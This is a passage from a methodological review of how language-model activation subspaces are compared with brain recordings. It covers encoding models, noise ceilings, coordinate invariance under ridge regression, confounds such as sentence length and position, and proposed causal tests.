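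Other measurements give mixed support. Rich learning should produce low-dimensional activity, but the frontal and parietal regions needed 15 to 19 components to explain 95% of the variance, compared with 9 in early visual cortex. Noise may account for many of these components, since two were enough to detect the orthogonal geometry. In recordings from two monkeys that judged either colour or motion, the orthogonal geometry fitted best in one animal and a model based on colour alone in the other.

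The scans also can't show that rich learning produced the geometry, because the researchers scanned people only after training, and someone who pays attention to the branches and ignores the leaves might show the same compression. The scaling that Tafazoli and colleagues found happened within blocks of trials, in monkeys that had already trained for years. This suggests that the brain can compress a feature quickly once it has learned the tasks.

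### Why recordings do not establish cause

None of these experiments removed a subspace from a brain, so none shows that a subspace is task-specific or task-general in the causal sense that matters for models. A classifier can decode information that the brain doesn't use, just as a probe can with a language model. Borgognon and colleagues removed directions from a decoder's input, which tested whether the decoder needed them but not whether the monkey needed them to walk.

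In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) did intervene in the brain, but on whole regions. Their mice heard two tones, waited, and licked a spout if the tones matched. In the medial prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained to decode the first tone from activity during the first delay could also decode the planned response during the second delay. The same subspace therefore seems to hold different kinds of memory. This subspace didn't appear when the mice listened passively, whereas the subspace for the tones themselves did.

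Inactivating either the medial prefrontal or the posterior parietal cortex with light generally impaired performance, which shows that both regions contribute to the task. But inactivating a region disrupts all its subspaces at once, so Osako and colleagues tested the memory and stimulus functions separately by silencing groups of units in recurrent networks trained to reproduce the mice's neural activity. This selectively impaired one function or the other, though the test was done in the networks, not in the mice.

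A more direct test would be to push a monkey's prefrontal activity along the shared colour direction during each of the three tasks. If the monkey uses this direction, a push towards "red" should make it look to the lower right in colour task A and to the upper right in colour task B. The same push should have little effect in the shape task, where colour is irrelevant.

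## Limits of comparing model subspaces with brain recordings

Researchers can give people and models the same sentences or pictures and test whether part of a model's activations carries the same information as a region of the brain. They usually do this by predicting brain recordings from the activations. Different parts of a model predict activity in different regions and at different times. But a good prediction can have many causes, so it is weak evidence that a model and a brain divide up processing in the same way.

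### Predicting a recording from an activation

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain responses from a model's activations:

y = Wh + noise

Here h is the activation for one stimulus, y lists the response of every voxel or electrode to that stimulus, and each row of W holds the weights for one voxel or electrode. Researchers fit W on some of the stimuli and use it to predict the responses to the others. They usually score it by the correlation r between the predicted and recorded responses. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, use a held-out R² instead:

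R² = 1 − (squared error of the encoding model) / (squared error of always predicting the training average)

This is negative when the activations predict worse than the average does.

Even a perfect model could not reach r = 1, because the brain's response to the same sentence varies each time. The noise ceiling estimates the highest correlation that this variation allows. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) divides each correlation by a ceiling of 0.32. A correlation of 0.16, which explains less than 3% of the variance, then becomes a "brain score" of 0.5.

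### Style, content, syntax and meaning

Saha and colleagues used encoding models to compare the subspaces they had trained on pairs of images and pairs of sentences. For vision, they used fMRI recordings of four people who had all viewed the same 1,000 images. The style subspace better predicted activity in V1 and V2, the first stages of visual cortex, while the content subspace better predicted activity in higher regions that help recognize objects.

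The language comparison used brain recordings for the 627 test sentences and focused on language cortex, the areas that respond more to words than to nonwords. The meaning subspace predicted responses in these areas better than the syntax subspace did, and the undivided activation predicted them best.

The vision result is stronger than the language result because the advantage reverses between brain regions. If the style subspace did better only because it had more dimensions or more variance, it should have done better in every region. Such a difference in dimensions or variance could explain why the meaning subspace did better than the syntax subspace.

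It is also unsurprising that the undivided activation did best, because a regression on it can use everything in both subspaces and the remainder, and can give zero weight to whatever doesn't help. The result therefore doesn't show that language cortex combines syntax and meaning.

Saha and colleagues also generated pictures from the sentences and ran them through vision models. The content subspace of these models predicted activity in language cortex almost as well as the language model's own activations. The vision models never received the sentences, so the prediction probably comes largely from what each sentence is about rather than from anything specific to how a language model processes text.

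### What remains after words, syntax and meaning

Reasoning is harder to isolate because a model's later layers still contain much of what the earlier layers computed. He, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Far from the Shallow*, tried to subtract it. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-14B and found that accuracy levelled off at layer 6 for grammar, layer 20 for the meaning of concepts, and layer 30 for inferences about which properties a new concept inherits. They then predicted each of these layers from the one before it in this sequence and kept the error. For reasoning, this gives

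reasoning part = h₃₀ − Ah₂₀

where h₂₀ and h₃₀ are the activations at the two layers, and A is a matrix fitted on 16 podcast episodes. They built a syntax part and a meaning part in the same way, and used the model's input layer as the word part. Each part is still a list of 5,120 numbers, so the method separates information without assigning it to subspaces of one layer.

The recordings came from 1,330 electrodes in nine neurosurgical patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. The reasoning part predicted activity best about 362 milliseconds after a word began, later than the other parts. The syntax part peaked just before the word began. Syntax was the best predictor at 166 electrodes, meaning at 161, reasoning at 128 and words at 42. The word and syntax parts had the highest correlations where they predicted activity. He and colleagues conclude that undivided activations mostly reveal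 these shallower features and hide the effects of deeper ones.

The label "reasoning" is uncertain, since this part contains anything in layer 30 that a linear map can't predict from layer 20. That could include information about the next word. According to *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026), language models gradually refine their features towards the next word in the second half of their layers, and layer 30 of 48 is in that half. In ordinary speech, a new word begins roughly every 300 to 400 milliseconds, so a peak at 362 milliseconds might partly reflect the brain's response to the next word. He et al. controlled for word onset and syllable rate, but this doesn't remove a response that depends on which word comes next. Adding the next word's features to the regression would test this explanation.

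### A few dozen dimensions carry the prediction

Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, asked how many dimensions of an activation an encoding model needs. They used reduced-rank regression, which works as follows:

1. Fit an encoding model to all the voxels or electrodes at once.
2. Find the k patterns across voxels or electrodes that account for most of the predicted responses.
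3. Keep only the k directions in activation space that produce those patterns.
4. Fit a new encoding model using only these directions, and raise k until the score reaches 99% of its maximum.

They applied this to the same podcast recordings, electrode recordings of three people watching a film, and fMRI recordings of eight people listening to stories. Between 1% and 3% of the dimensions were enough, with an average of 20 dimensions for the podcast. Matching their performance usually took hundreds of the activations' leading principal components, so the directions with the most variance in the model are not the ones that best predict the brain.

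A subspace fitted to other participants also worked well for a new participant, once the researchers fitted new weights from the subspace to that person's recordings. The directions therefore reflect something people have in common. The directions transferred less well between datasets.

A low rank doesn't imply a close match between model and brain. The rank is relative to the best score each model achieves, however low, and the finding also holds for a GPT-2 with random weights. Paris and Finn can't tell whether the recordings contain only a few dozen dimensions of usable signal or whether the models lack the rest. They also didn't ablate the directions that predict the recordings, so any of these directions may have no effect on what the model does.

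### A logic network and a logic subspace

Kean and Boix-Adsera draw an analogy between their two-dimensional subspace in Qwen3-8B and the human network for formal reasoning, but they don't map one onto the other. The human network, which Kean and others described (2025, 2026), is separate from the language network and from the multiple-demand network, which supports many kinds of task.

The evidence for the brain network is that it is more active during logic tasks than during other tasks, while the evidence for the subspace comes from ablation and retention. The network is also a set of brain regions, which makes it more like a set of neurons than like a subspace, which can involve every neuron.

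Activity in the brain's logic network separates logic tasks from other tasks, whereas position in Qwen's subspace separates valid arguments from invalid ones. If the brain network were equally active for valid and invalid arguments, an encoding model that used only the subspace's valid/invalid distinction would fail to predict how the network's activity changes from one argument to the next, even if both the network and the subspace were specific to logic. An encoding model tests whether two systems vary together across stimuli, but systems that serve the same function may not do so.

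### Changing the coordinates leaves the fit unchanged

Saha and colleagues' main claim is that functions can separate along rotated or skewed axes when they do not separate by neuron. An ordinary encoding model can't show which of these axes the brain uses. Let g = Qh be the activation in new coordinates, where Q is any invertible matrix:

Wh = (WQ⁻¹)(Qh) = W′g, with W′ = WQ⁻¹

‖y − Wh‖² = ‖y − W′g‖²

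Any prediction that can be made from h can therefore also be made from g, so the best fit makes the same predictions in both coordinate systems. For example, if a voxel's response is 3h₁ + h₂ and the new coordinates are g₁ = h₁ + h₂ and g₂ = h₁ − h₂, the response is also 2g₁ + g₂.

A subspace's score in an encoding model depends on which weighted sums of the activation it contains, not on the axes used to describe them. Encoding models can therefore compare two different subspaces, such as one for style and one for content. They can't show that a rotated description of the whole activation is closer to the brain than a description by neuron.

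Most studies use ridge regression, which minimizes

‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖W‖²

where λ sets the cost of large weights. In the example, the squared weights add up to 10 in the old coordinates and 5 in the new ones, so the penalty differs. The difference arises only because the new coordinates stretch every length by √2. If we divide them by √2, the weights become 2.83 and 1.41, and their squares again add up to 10. Rotations and reflections leave a ridge fit unchanged, but stretching does not. Multiplying h₂ by 10 cuts its weight from 1 to 0.1 and its penalty from 1 to 0.01, so the regression can use h₂ almost for free. If a skewed map scores better than a rotation under ridge regression, the reason may be that it stretched the useful directions.

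*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice of rescaling every coordinate to the same variance before fitting. This removes any stretching along the axes but makes the fit depend on how the axes are rotated. If h₁ has a variance of 100 and h₂ a variance of 1, rescaling makes them equal. But if we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, both new coordinates already have the same variance, so rescaling leaves most of the variation along the old h₁ direction.

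The other case arises when an activation has more dimensions than there are training stimuli. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 dimensions, and the larger of two experiments in a popular dataset has 384 sentences. Many choices of W then fit the training data perfectly, and software usually picks the one with the smallest weights. As Hadidi and colleagues note, this choice is the limit of ridge regression as λ approaches zero, so stretching the axes can affect the score here too. A higher score does not show that the brain uses a particular set of axes in any of these cases.

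### Larger subspaces and correlated features

A subspace with more dimensions gives the regression more predictors, and under ridge regression a subspace with more variance also has an advantage. A fair comparison therefore has to match the subspaces in both dimensionality and variance.

Even subspaces of equal rank can differ in intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions, possibly curved, in which the activations vary. Cheng and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension at each layer of six language models and three speech models. Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better, with a rank correlation of 0.76 for fMRI and 0.43 for electrode recordings. The researchers take a high intrinsic dimension as a sign that a layer represents abstract meaning, and they found that training models to predict brain activity increased both intrinsic dimension and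 the representation of meaning. They may be right, but the result also means that one subspace could predict brain activity better than another because its activations vary in more directions.

The relationship between intrinsic dimension and brain-alignment scores may not hold everywhere. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that intrinsic dimension did not reproduce the pattern of these scores across layers for people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French.

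A subspace can also predict a brain region without containing the feature that the region responds to, if it contains a correlated feature. Suppose a region responds only to feature a, and feature b has a correlation of 0.8 with a. A subspace that contains only b will predict the region with 80% of the correlation that a achieves. In practice, Paris and Finn could decode the recording's sound volume more easily from their brain-predictive subspace than from principal components, although the language models had received only a transcript. The subspace must have contained information from the text that correlates with volume.

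One remedy is to fit the competing features together. If a language model's activations reach an R² of 0.10, simple features reach 0.08, and both together reach 0.11, the activations add 0.03 beyond the simple features. The other 0.07, or 70% of what the activations explain, is shared with the simple features. This method can't identify the cause of the shared part, which might come from either set of features or from something correlated with both.

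### How much do simple features explain?

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT-2 XL accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one brain dataset. They also found that models that were better at predicting the next word were better at predicting brain recordings. Feghhi and colleagues re-examined the three datasets from that study, and Hadidi and colleagues later extended the work to 45 models.

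One problem was that the original study assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could appear in both. Recordings made close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. To show this effect, Hadidi and colleagues built features with no linguistic content that only have similar values at neighbouring moments in the same passage. With random splits, GPT-2 XL did not predict any of the three datasets significantly better than these features. When whole passages were held out, GPT-2 XL still predicted some of the activity, while the features, by construction, predicted none.

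The choice of split reversed the comparison between layers. In the dataset of short passages, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers scored best with random splits, while its middle layers scored best with whole passages held out. Layer scores under the two kinds of split had a correlation of −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined activations across tokens. A comparison between subspaces could presumably reverse in the same way.

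The ranking of models also depended on how the researchers combined activations across a sentence's tokens. Models that read from left to right did significantly better than models that also see later words in 51% of comparisons when the researchers used only the last token, but in fewer than 10% when they averaged or summed all the tokens.

With whole passages held out, three simple features accounted for over 85% of the variance that GPT-2 XL still explained in the passage dataset: a sentence's position in its passage, its number of words, and word embeddings that ignore context. Position and number of words alone accounted for over 98% of the variance that an untrained GPT-2 XL explained. Feghhi and colleagues explain that a network with random weights can encode sentence length because the activation function in its first MLP produces outputs with a positive average, so their sum over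 a sentence's tokens grows with each word.

This criticism applies to Saha and colleagues' language result, which uses the same passage dataset. Position and word count accounted for about 55% of what the word embeddings explained and over 80% of what a set of syntactic features explained. Hadidi and colleagues conclude that the dataset is not well suited to identifying which linguistic features drive the predictions. Syntax may have done worse than meaning because these recordings contain little syntactic signal distinguishable from word count and position.

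The critics' own results have limits. Position may be a proxy for real linguistic processing, since a sentence's meaning builds up as it goes on. Small, noisy datasets favour a few simple features over thousands of activations. Random splits are not typical of the field, as only one of the 28 studies the critics reviewed on other datasets used them.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reached a more negative conclusion using larger recordings. A model's activations had to outperform controls such as random features with the same number of dimensions and the model's own activations shifted in time. They also had to reproduce how brains resemble one another. The activations outperformed a set of simple features in 196 of 414 prediction tests, but did not meet the full criteria in any of them.

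That result is hard to interpret because only 35 of the 414 tests produced a positive correlation. Other researchers obtained reliable predictions from the podcast recordings, one of Jia's datasets, so the encoding models here may have been too weak. Jia checked that the method could detect responses to the start of a word, similarity between brains, and an artificial signal, but none of these checks tested whether it could detect a known effect of a language model.

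### Replies from defenders of brain scores

Parra tested 19 language models on 243 sentences that six people read from the same passage dataset. The main results held when the recordings were reduced to 50 principal components, so the large number of voxels did not cause them.

The results also held with two similarity measures that don't use regression. Centred kernel alignment measures whether pairs of sentences that are similar in the model are also similar in the brain. Gromov-Wasserstein distance finds the matching between two sets of points that best preserves the distances within each set. Agreement between these different measures is reassuring, but it doesn't remove confounds, since two long sentences could be similar in both model and brain because of their length. Rotating the activations changes neither measure, so they can't distinguish neurons from rotated directions either.

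Three models trained on proteins showed no alignment with the brain, which is evidence against the idea that every trained transformer would align with it. Removing the language models' information about word order lowered brain scores by up to 0.4, which suggests that sentence structure matters. But positional information also encodes sentence length, which was one of the critics' simple features. Adding length and position as competing features would help separate these explanations.

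Cheng and colleagues give up the claim that next-word prediction explains the match between models and brains, since models predict the next word best from their last layer but predict brain activity best from their middle layers. They argue instead that the two match because both extract abstract meaning. If so, the similarity is real, but models and brains may represent similar things without computing them in similar ways.

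### What the recordings leave out

If half of the neurons in an fMRI voxel respond more to valid arguments and half respond more to invalid ones by the same amount, the voxel's total response is the same for both, and no encoding model can recover the difference. Implanted electrodes record faster than fMRI but cover only the sites where surgeons place them.

The recording method seems to affect which subspace predicts brain activity. Paris and Finn measured which linguistic features were easier to decode from each brain-predictive subspace than from principal components. The profiles for the two electrode datasets were similar (a correlation of 0.70), but neither was related to the fMRI profile (−0.11 and −0.12). Word concreteness, for instance, stood out only with fMRI. The fMRI dataset also used different stimuli, but the two electrode datasets had similar profiles even though their stimuli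 differed.

Most of these experiments never change the task. *Linguistics and human brain* notes that they largely rely on passive reading or listening to stories. If people only listen, the part of their brain activity that encodes the task stays roughly constant, and so does the task vector of a model reading the transcript. Encoding models rely on changes from one moment to the next, so they can't detect this constant part. These experiments can therefore match the contents of a story between model and brain, but not what distinguishes one task from another.

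Researchers can't ablate a subspace in a healthy person's brain. They can remove one from the model's activations before fitting the regression, but this tests only the regression. Jia, who ran tests of this kind, states that they are not biological interventions. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* describes the underlying mistake as reasoning in the wrong direction. A model that closely resembles the brain should predict brain activity, but a model can predict brain activity without closely resembling the brain.

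### A stronger comparison

A stronger experiment would have people and a model perform the same set of tasks on the same stimuli. For example, both could read the same short arguments and judge whether each one is valid, whether its conclusion is true, or whether it contains a given word. Any difference between these conditions would then come from the task, not the text. Varying which button people press for each answer would separate the judgement from the movement.

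The researchers would choose the model's subspaces by ablation before looking at any brain data. They would match the subspaces in rank, variance and intrinsic dimension, and include length, position and the response as competing features. They would also have to keep whole blocks of trials out of the training set. The most convincing result would be a reversal like the one in visual cortex, with the logic subspace predicting the logic network best and a language subspace predicting the language network best. How well one person's brain predicts another's would give a realistic upper limit for the model's predictions.

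Researchers could run another test without new recordings by ablating the 20 or so directions in a language model that predict brain recordings, then ablating other directions matched in rank and variance. If the first ablation impaired comprehension much more, the directions that predict brain recordings would also be important for the model's comprehension.

The mapping should also predict results that researchers did not use to build it. Suppose ablating a subspace stops a model from judging validity but not truth, and that subspace best predicts activity in one brain region. Damaging that region, or briefly disrupting it with magnetic stimulation, should then impair people's judgements of validity but not of truth. Disrupting a region matched to the subspace for judging truth should have the opposite effect.

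A lesion affects every subspace in a brain region at once, so success would support a match between a model subspace and a brain region, but not between a model subspace and a brain subspace. Testing for a match between subspaces would require pushing brain activity along a chosen direction, as in the test proposed for monkeys. Animals can't judge written arguments, so it may be better to start with simpler tasks that both animals and models can learn.
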